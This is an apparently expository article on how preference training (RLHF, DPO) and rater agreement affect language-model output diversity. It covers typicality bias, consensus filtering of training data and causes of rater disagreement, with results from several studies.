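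This version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. The divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. But the corrected models had lower *entropy*, the study's measure of diversity, than the standard ones in all 18 settings. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the restriction to likely answers concentrates the outputs. More generally, matching raters' preferences doesn't guarantee varied outputs, because a model that reproduces a 95:5 split between two answers will still give the favored one 95% of the time.

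### Why the target often has a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a model's outputs would look like if training worked perfectly. They start from the same ratio between two answers and find that common settings often produce a target with nearly all its probability on one kind of good answer. More computing power or a better training algorithm wouldn't help, because it would only bring the model closer to that target.

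Small differences in reward can give the target a single peak, as in the table above, but it can also have one when several answers have exactly the same reward. The reward factor is then 1, so the starting odds between those answers remain. If one correct solution starts out 15 times as likely as another, the ideal trained model keeps that 15-to-1 ratio, and lowering β doesn't change it. Equal rewards are common when a program checks the answers and gives every correct one a reward of 1.

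To test this, the researchers trained a model with three billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving the same number every time. In most of those runs the number was 1, which the model favoured before training.

These runs narrowed more than the theory requires. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds, so a model that sometimes wrote 2 should have kept doing so, and something in the training process must have removed the rarer answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only pushes against it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds another possible cause. If a model's architecture cannot represent the ideal mixture of good answers,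 a small β can drive it towards a few outputs it can represent.

Changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's bias remains under a family of alternatives to KL, and GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL penalty can also produce a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards instead. Among answers above a quality threshold, it gives the rarer ones a bonus just large enough to offset their lower starting probability. In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still got the format right.

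The gains were smaller on open-ended requests. The untrained model gave about 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per request, standard reinforcement learning gave 3.9 to 4.0, and the two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of around 0.25. MARA did not improve a measure based on sentence embeddings, but it raised the score from a second reward model not used in training, so the extra variety apparently did not come from worse answers.

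### What happens with a planted bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing the amplification formula. They signed pairs of answers with first names that American readers associate with women or men and with black or white people. Sixty simulated raters with built-in preferences for some names then voted on the pairs, four raters to each pair. The starting models signed with each group of names about equally often.

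All three groups of simulated raters leaned towards women's names, and after DPO the smaller of two models put 96% of its probability on them. For names associated with black people, one group, a third of the raters, leaned against the majority, but its votes preserved almost no variety. When two answers differed only in the name, the favoured side won about two thirds of the votes, yet after DPO the model put 99% of its probability on that side.

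The votes were artificial, and a signature is an unusually easy feature for a model to learn. Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between pairs of answers by 227 real annotators. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, beat plain ones at about the same rate. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens. But the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs.

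Two equally strong preferences therefore had very different effects. The formula describes where ideal training on two given answers would end. Real training updates a network on a limited number of comparisons, in which length, formatting and quality all vary together, and it stops well before that point. The formula is a better guide to which way a majority pushes a model than to how far the model will move.

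### A shared taste for the familiar

Raters who agree may be recognising quality, or they may just like the same things. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people share a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text over equally good but less usual text. They draw on established findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

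The model adds this taste to the reward. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity, because a base model learns which text is common in a very large body of writing:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise. Since the noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels in any comparison. Substituting this reward into the optimal solution gives a factor of $\exp(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. It combines with the starting probability:

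$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, and the trained model's odds of giving one rather than the other are the base model's odds raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the common answer's advantage over the rare one. For equally good answers, this has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. The effect should be strongest for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers, because those answers differ too little in quality to outweigh the raters' taste for common ones.

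Suppose a base model produces one joke three times as often as another that is just as funny. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, γ is 2.14, and the odds rise from 3:1 to about 10:1. If the raters were unbiased, they would split evenly between the two jokes and the odds would stay at 3:1.

A shared preference for familiar answers would also raise agreement scores. When two answers are equally good, raters who all prefer the familiar one would agree more often than unbiased raters, who would agree only by chance. A developer who sees this high agreement might reasonably take it as a sign that the raters worked carefully.

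### Familiarity or quality?

The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, the predecessor of the HelpSteer2 dataset, in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

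These estimates can't simply go into the formula for γ as they did in the joke example, because α depends on HelpSteer's rating scale and β depends on the scale of whichever reward model a developer uses. Zhang and colleagues also measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.006 on the whole-answer scale, so with β = 0.5, γ is only about 1.01. The HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to explain why long answers narrow.

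The estimates may also measure something other than a liking for familiarity. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation, tone and level of detail. A base model likely assigns a higher probability to a clear, fluent answer than to a clumsy one, and raters are right to find the clear answer more helpful. If so, α would partly measure real quality that the correctness ratings missed. The similar estimates from the two base models don't rule this out, because both models would assign a higher probability to fluent writing.

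The estimate of α could also be too low. If easy text seems truer, raters may have given familiar answers higher correctness scores than they deserved. Matching the pairs on correctness would then hide part of the bias.

More votes of the same kind wouldn't resolve the question. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can reveal how raters' biases differ but not how large their shared bias is. If every rater favours familiar text to the same degree, the data look exactly as they would if familiar text really were better. Researchers need information from outside the votes. For example, they could make some phrases familiar to a random half of the raters, then have both halves judge the same answers.

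### Would a more varied rater pool share the bias?

The psychological tendencies behind typicality bias seem very general, so recruiting raters of different ages, incomes or nationalities probably wouldn't remove them. But what people find familiar depends on what they have read. Someone who grew up with Nigerian newspapers may find a phrase ordinary that an American rater finds odd. A base model trained mostly on American text would match the American rater's judgment by giving the phrase a low probability.

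A varied pool might therefore weaken the push towards the base model's most probable answers, even if every rater likes familiar text. Suppose half the raters have an α of 0.57, and the other half have an α of zero because their tastes are unrelated to the base model's probabilities. The pooled α would be roughly 0.29. In the joke example, the odds of the common joke would still rise, but from 3:1 to about 5.6:1 instead of 10:1. The HelpSteer estimates combine all the raters, so they don't show whether α varies between groups.

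Recruiting raters from different backgrounds would help much less if they have read the same websites or worked from the same instructions. Training methods that give more weight to groups with different preferences wouldn't fix that either. Ferrara and colleagues tried one of these methods, Group-DRO, on the signature data, and it removed only 4% to 18% of the shift that DPO had caused. The groups mostly shared the bias, so there was little disagreement for the method to use.

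The paper's own method, bias-adjusted DPO, estimates how strongly raters favour a named feature and keeps that preference out of the trained model. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the signature experiment and about half of the added length on MultiPref. A developer cannot tell bias from quality using the votes alone, so they have to name the feature in advance and decide how often it should appear. Names and length are easy to detect automatically, but familiarity is harder because the obvious measure, the probability the base model assigns to a response, also reflects fluency.

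### Recovering variety with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues' practical remedy needs no training. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for a joke about coffee, it gives one particular joke, and in their example the model told the same pun about a mugging five times. Asking for five jokes at once should produce more variety, because a typical list contains five different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* also asks for a probability with each response, in the hope that the model will reproduce the range of answers it learned in pretraining.

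When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it said California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. When they instead asked for states with probabilities and averaged ten attempts, the results were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset.

The diversity score for creative writing is the same kind of embedding-based score that Karouzos and colleagues used, expressed as a percentage. The table shows averages across the models tested.

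| Task | One answer at a time | List of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking only for a list produced 59% to 89% of that gain. Human judges saw a clearer benefit from also asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of poems 1.90 for single requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for Verbalized Sampling. For stories, a list made almost no difference, while Verbalized Sampling raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.06. For jokes, the list produced nearly all of the improvement.

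*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities had no consistent advantage over asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, adding probabilities raised one Llama model's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. Asking for many answers together may matter most, and the probabilities may help mainly in longer creative work.

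Zhang and colleagues also tested Verbalized Sampling on Tulu 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint for each training stage. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30% throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling retained about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with about a quarter for direct requests. Much of the variety was evidently still in the model, and users could recover it by changing the prompt.

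This recovery doesn't show that typicality bias caused the collapse, because a model narrowed by a low β or by imitating a narrow set of examples could respond to the prompt in the same way. Tulu 3 lost more than half of the base model's diversity before DPO began, so raters' comparisons at the DPO stage can't explain that loss. DPO then roughly halved what was left, which could happen if it amplified a majority preference, a shared taste for familiar poems, or both.

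## What happens when training data are selected for rater agreement?

If majorities and shared tastes narrow a model's outputs, the choice of training data should matter. A developer who keeps only unanimous comparisons removes the split votes that would have kept the reward model's scores closer together. Researchers have trained models on data with different levels of agreement, but they mostly measured quality rather than variety. Mixing in contested comparisons helped in some experiments, removing them helped in others, and training on contested comparisons alone worked badly.

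### Four levels of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor ran an early test on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the pairs that more than one person had judged. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, another contained those with the lowest, a mixed set matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other random comparisons.

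The reward model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate, and its accuracy rose fastest. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs learned slowly and ended up clearly less accurate than the other three.

The researchers also tested which qualities each reward model had learned to recognise. They used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that experts had rated for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each model's scores and the experts' ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

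| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The mixed-agreement set did best on coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement set did far better on factual consistency. Both averaged 0.57 across the four qualities, below the random sample's 0.63. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement is better than maximum agreement. Their accuracy results support this, but the expert ratings suggest that the best choice depends on which qualities a developer cares about.

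The lowest-agreement set came last on all four qualities, though earlier in training it scored higher than the mixed set on consistency. It did poorly because when votes split almost evenly, the label is close to random, and a reward model can learn little from it about which summary is better. Contested comparisons may still be useful in a mixture, where the model can learn the basics from clearer comparisons.

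Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small language model to write summaries. They scored the results with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The mixed set led to the highest scores before the models began to overfit, and the lowest-agreement set led to the poorest. With the high-agreement reward model, two of the three ROUGE measures didn't improve. But ROUGE is a weak test of quality. On SummEval, its correlation with the experts' coherence ratings was between 0.07 and 0.25, lower than the high-agreement reward model's.

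The four sets differed in more than agreement. The researchers favoured comparisons with many repeat votes when they chose the highest- and lowest-agreement pairs, but few comparisons had any repeat votes, so the random set ended up similar to the mixed one. The test comparisons were also a random sample, so they resembled the mixed training set more than either extreme, which probably made the model trained on that set more accurate.

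### Do unanimous comparisons teach only obvious differences?

Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends on how far apart two answers are in quality. In their example, if one copy of the Mona Lisa is clearly worse than another, nearly everyone will choose the same one, but people will disagree about two copies of similar quality. A reward model trained only on the easy choices can succeed by detecting crude faults. It would then be of little use for choosing between two competent answers, which is mostly what it has to do once a language model is reasonably good.

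Some independent evidence also links agreement to obviousness. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of data for testing automated judges of AI agents, three annotators compared 150 pairs and reported how certain they were. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109.

But selecting for agreement doesn't always select easy pairs. *PADMÉ* also used AI judges to filter the pairs, which raised agreement among the human annotators but barely changed their average confidence, from 1.49 out of 2 before filtering to 1.51 after two rounds. Apparently, a filter can remove confusing pairs and still leave difficult ones.

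The SummEval results only partly fit the explanation. Gooding and Mansoor consider grammar easy to label and factual correctness hard, and they think human judgement is especially valuable for the latter. If a reward model learns only superficial distinctions from unanimous comparisons, the high-agreement model should have been good at fluency and poor at factual consistency. But it was about as good as the mixed model at fluency and more than twice as good at consistency.

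Almost all raters who notice a factual error may prefer the other response, whereas they may disagree more about coherence and relevance. If so, unanimous comparisons would mostly reflect qualities that people judge by a shared standard, whether or not those qualities are superficial. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to judge factual accuracy reliably but have few examples from which to learn about other qualities.

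*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a related result for data scored by a reward model. Researchers generated 200 answers to each prompt and built training pairs with different score gaps. Pairs with small gaps worked poorly, but pairing the best of the 200 answers with the worst wasn't the best choice either. In most cases, it worked better to pair an answer two standard deviations above the average score with one two standard deviations below it. The size of the gap may not be the only reason, since the worst of 200 answers may also be unusual in ways that make it a poor example.

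### Five ways to treat disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared ways of turning conflicting ratings into training data. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. The participants rated 1,761 answers for toxicity on a five-point scale, giving 5,475 ratings, or about three per answer. They disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers, counting a one-point difference as disagreement.

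The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with between one and 14 billion parameters. All were "uncensored" or similar versions with weakened safety training, so they had plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The next table shows the average change from the original models. The label counts are upper limits calculated from the dataset's size, because Ali and colleagues don't report how many training pairs each method produced.

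| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority vote, and about six times as much as training only on items on which all raters agreed. They take this as evidence that disagreement carries information that voting and filtering discard.

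The result for full consensus is hard to interpret because only about a seventh of the answers were unanimous. With fewer examples, DPO makes fewer updates, so a model usually stays closer to its starting point whatever the labels are. The small reduction in toxicity may therefore have had little to do with unanimity. A random sample of 260 answers would have made a fair comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

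Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare, since each gives one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did. It also reduced toxicity nearly as much as keeping every rating, with less than a third as many labels, so the number of labels can't explain most of the difference between keeping every rating and majority voting.

That difference may still reflect the use of five-point scales more than minority opinions. If three people answer "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", no rating has a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. Their majority vote must often have amounted to picking one rater, which would explain why it barely outperformed that method. Averaging the three ratings gives "neutral", a sensible summary of all of them. Three raters who choose between two answers always produce a majority, so the 53% figure probably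 doesn't apply to ordinary preference comparisons.

Ali and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Full consensus lowered the score of the largest model, Qwen3-14B, from 56.9% to 51.4%, while keeping every rating raised it to 59.4%. The other six models showed no consistent pattern. Under full consensus, five stayed within 1.3 points of their original scores, and the sixth fell three points from 24.8%, which was already about the score expected from guessing among four options. One model's decline is too little evidence to conclude that training on unanimous data damages general knowledge. The study also trained models on ratings from separate social groups, but this tests the effect of who the raters are, not how much they agree.

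### Unanimous labels for an engaging chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbot characters more engaging, provides a better-controlled comparison. Its developers had three annotators judge each pair of replies from real conversations. They trained reward models on three versions of the data. The first contained only unanimous pairs, the second contained every label, including conflicting ones, and the third contained one randomly chosen label for every pair.

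Reward models trained on unanimous data, every label or random single labels worked about equally well. The developers tested two types of model, one that scores a single reply and one that takes both replies as input. On unanimous test pairs, the second type was right 67.1% of the time before training. After training, it was right 72.9% of the time with unanimous data, 72.1% with every label and 72.5% with random single labels. For the first type, the three scores were within 0.4 points of each other.

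The unanimous set was necessarily smaller than the random-label set, so the reward model learned more from each unanimous pair on average. But including the contested pairs did almost no harm, even though some of their labels contradicted each other. A developer who has already paid for those labels has little reason to delete them, and one who is still collecting data could get single judgments on more pairs instead of paying three people to judge the same pair.

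Agreement mattered more in the test data than in the training data. When the developers tested the same models against single random labels, training appeared to make little difference. The score of the reward model that takes both replies as input rose only from 59.1% to between 60.6% and 61.5%. The improvement was clear on unanimous pairs, but random labels on contested pairs hid much of it. This is a good argument for consensus in evaluation, though a test made only of unanimous pairs can't be used to measure how a reward model handles contested ones.

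The *CharacterFlywheel* developers caution that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Gooding and Mansoor's result for factual consistency also suggests this. The *CharacterFlywheel* developers did keep only high-consensus data for another part of their system, which decides when to generate an image.

### When removing hard comparisons helps

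Much of the recent evidence for filtering comes from studies that select comparisons by difficulty or by the gap between two answers' scores. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by training models on half of a preference dataset and checking how badly they predicted preferences in the other half. The same comparisons tended to be hard for different models. Training only on the easier comparisons raised win rates by 9–16% over standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

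Labelling errors don't seem to explain why hard comparisons did harm. If most of the hardest 40% had been labelled wrongly, reversing their labels should have improved results, but it didn't. The best amount of data to keep depended on model size. A model with three billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. If this trend continues, the largest current models may have little to gain from filtering out hard comparisons.

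Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that the training method matters too. They drew 5,000 comparisons from each of three ranges of score gap in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by AI raters. DPO worked best on the largest gaps and worst on the smallest. When two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the one it is meant to promote.

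Pang and colleagues then applied DPO to the clear comparisons, followed by SFT on the preferred answers from the small-gap ones. This worked better than applying DPO to all the comparisons. The small-gap comparisons still contained useful examples of good answers, even though they were poor examples of the difference between a better answer and a worse one.

Other studies differ on which comparisons are worth keeping. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained only on "robust" comparisons, those it could learn reliably, led to a better language model than one trained on the full dataset. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead selected comparisons for their difficulty, and 10% of the data often matched or beat all of it. The two studies define difficulty differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but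 they make it hard to defend any general rule for or against hard comparisons.

These measures all differ from agreement among people. An AI rater can give two answers similar scores because they are equally good in every way, or because one is warmer and the other more precise. People might have no strong preference in the first case and be sharply divided in the second. A filter based on score gaps would remove both pairs.

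The tests may also favour filtering. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), researchers checked common preference datasets against an independent reward model. In four of them, it agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded preferences. The researchers then built a new dataset from comparisons on which the labels and the reward model agreed, which made the reward model an extra rater whose disagreement could exclude a comparison. If a language model with preferences similar to the reward model's later judges the trained model's answers, filtering that strengthens those preferences will raise the win rate whether or not the answers are better.

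Developers could also keep the contested comparisons and use agreement to show how strong each preference is. In experiments described in *ResponseRank* (2025), one option was to train a reward model towards the average opinion, so that a 60:40 split would teach it a weak preference instead of a firm one.

### Agreement among AI evaluators

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a strict consensus filter in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. They generated 54,236 answers with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and had three copies of Qwen3-8B score each answer out of ten, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. An answer counted as a good example if all three scores were at least 7 and as a bad example if all were 4 or lower, provided that the scores didn't vary too much. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 points. Only 1,871 answers (3.45%)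 passed the filter.

Training on these answers raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o marked out of ten, from 7.41 to 7.50. Training on a random sample of the same size lowered it to 7.10. On IFEval, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.3%, compared with 52.8% for the random sample. A program marks the IFEval answers, so that result doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

The filter clearly selected better training data than chance did, but it is less clear that agreement was the reason. The three evaluators scored different qualities, so their scores agreed when an answer was good or bad in every respect. The filter therefore also selected extremes, with average scores of 9.23 for good examples and 2.42 for bad ones.

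The researchers tried to isolate the effect of agreement by removing the limit on variation between scores, and the MT-Bench score fell to 7.20 with the number of examples held equal. But the comparison may have changed something besides agreement. The limit was a variance of 2.5, and three scores between 7 and 10 can exceed that only if they are almost as far apart as possible, such as 7, 7 and 10. Removing the limit should therefore have added few answers, yet the set more than doubled, to 4,297.

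Another test also suggests a smaller role for consensus. Requiring the three evaluators to agree, without the fourth, gave a score of 7.24, which is better than no filtering (7.05) but lower than the original model's 7.41. Adding the fourth evaluator removed only 172 more answers and accounted for the rest of the gain. With a Llama model instead of Mistral, the MT-Bench score fell slightly with the complete filter, from 7.85 to 7.80.

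The Mistral model's score on the mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have penalised long derivations, or that few mathematical answers passed the filter. Every other training method they compared also lowered the mathematics score, so consensus filtering wasn't the only possible cause.

### From agreement to output diversity

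Accuracy, toxicity and win rates don't show whether a model's answers have become more alike. Ali and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of zero, at which a model always chooses its most probable next word, so they couldn't have seen a change in output diversity. Gooding and Mansoor measured how closely summaries matched a reference, and that match can improve whether or not repeated summaries of the same post become more similar.

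Yao and colleagues measured the diversity of the training data. They sorted the full pool of answers into 200 groups by meaning. The filtered set covered 184 groups, and a random sample of the same size covered 187. The filtered answers also shared slightly more phrases than the randomly sampled ones. A strict filter can evidently leave a broad range of topics in the data. But a model learns from which answers are labelled as better, so it could still learn the same narrow style for all of those topics.

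*Diverging Preferences* relates more directly to the amplification described earlier. It compared reward models trained on majority labels with ones trained on every annotator's label, measuring how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. On MultiPref comparisons where annotators agreed, the majority-label model gave the answer it favoured an average 79% chance of being preferred, while the all-label model gave it 67%. On comparisons that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%.

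These differences could matter a good deal after RLHF. Suppose a language model initially gives two answers equally often, and most people consider them equally good. With β = 0.5, the formula predicts that the higher-scoring answer's share would rise to about 79% with the majority-label reward model and 66% with the all-label one. With β = 0.1, both shares would exceed 95%. This is only a rough guide because the calculation treats an average probability as if it applied to a single comparison. On HelpSteer2, the two reward models' average probabilities for ties were closer together, at 67% and 63%, which would give shares of about 80% and 74% with β = 0.5.

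Keeping every label therefore made the reward models less decisive, but even these models scored the answers in contested comparisons about as far apart as those in agreed ones. A language model trained on their scores would still learn to favour one side of questions that divide people.

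## When does disagreement between raters carry information, and when is it error?

A reward model that treats comparisons raters disagreed on the same as those they agreed on may be ignoring noise or losing real information. A majority vote corrects the mistake if one rater misread a date, but if two raters wanted answers of different lengths, it discards a preference that many users may share. It isn't possible to tell from the votes alone which happened.

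### What agreement is good for

Checking agreement is an easy way to catch careless raters. Someone who contradicts everyone else over hundreds of items has probably misunderstood the task or stopped reading. When careful raters split on one type of item, the instructions may be at fault, which is why the HelpSteer2 team clarified its guidelines for awkward cases. Ignoring low agreement can harm training, since Gooding and Mansoor got their worst reward model from the comparisons with the lowest agreement.

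When a question has one right answer and raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests AI judges on 1,248 decisions about citations, such as whether a source supports the claim that cites it. If two judges disagree about a citation, one would reward a model for behaviour the other would punish. Developers can reduce this noise by choosing judges that tend to agree or by combining several. But on the disputed cases, no single judge reliably matched the final human decision, so someone still had to check the sources.

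Raters with different beliefs can still agree when the question is precise. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a critique whose strength raters scored similarly, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. A developer who sees low agreement should therefore consider improving the question before concluding that people want different things.

### Raters with no settled preference

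People also give answers when they have no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, apparently because many people had no opinion and answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' responses on a range from strong signal to none. A response carries a strong signal when the rater has a stable view, understands the criterion as the researchers do, and can express that view through the interface. These conditions probably hold for many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

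Differences between scores are partly informative when raters form a preference on the spot. In one example, a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored it 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, so each score may reflect something the rater values.

Disagreement carries no information when the content gives a rater no basis for a preference, or when the rater misreads the task. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Giving minority votes more weight wouldn't help here, because there is no minority view to preserve.

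These examples come from the PRISM conversations, where the researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to absent preferences, 32% to preferences formed on the spot and 9% to mistakes such as not reading the answer. They counted only one case as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. These shares describe only inconsistent scores, so they don't mean that most ratings reflect no preference. The researchers also used the content to classify the cases, treating wide swings on greetings and plain facts as absent preferences because they saw nothing there to prefer.

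Small changes in wording can also change a rater's score. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for essentially the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts the results in one direction, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias.

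Another possible explanation is that the test favours strict raters, since a person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who filtered for consistency could then remove a permissive view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Why raters split

*Diverging Preferences* argues that most disagreement isn't error. Its researchers counted a comparison as divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then examined samples by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories. One comparison could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

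| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

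The most common cause of disagreement was length. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. A rater could prefer either answer without being mistaken. Even the last row isn't all rater error, because two people can notice the same flaw and disagree about how much it matters.

The true share of random disagreement is probably higher than the table shows, because the definition excluded comparisons on which no rater had more than a slight preference, and people are less consistent about those. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called an answer much better chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for answers they had called slightly better.

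The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers instead of asking the raters. When two answers differ in length, the raters may be disagreeing about something else. Counting how often answers differ in length when raters agree would help show whether length causes the splits.

*Diverging Preferences* tested how well the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers identifies comparisons that sharply divided raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, whether trained on majority labels or on all labels. Models that also predicted the spread of ratings scored up to 0.65.

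An AI judge also often picked a winner when people disagreed. It did so in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When people disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request or refused, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

For ambiguous prompts, the judge also gave higher scores to answers that covered several readings (8.5 out of 10 on average) than to answers that asked the user to clarify (6.9). Training a model to score well with this judge would discourage clarifying questions, which some users may prefer. The researchers still see a use for consensus in choosing test items, since they recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks.

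### Twenty-five ratings for every answer

Three or four votes can't reliably distinguish a 60:40 split from a 90:10 one. Jiang and colleagues collected many more ratings per item for Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended requests. They chose 15 varied answers to each of 50 prompts and had 25 people score every answer from 1 to 5, which produced 18,750 scores. They also collected 25 judgements on each of ten pairs of answers per prompt, or 12,500 comparisons.

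Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. On some pairs, their choices spread almost evenly over all five options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. All of them spoke English as their first language, so people who share a first language can still disagree a great deal.

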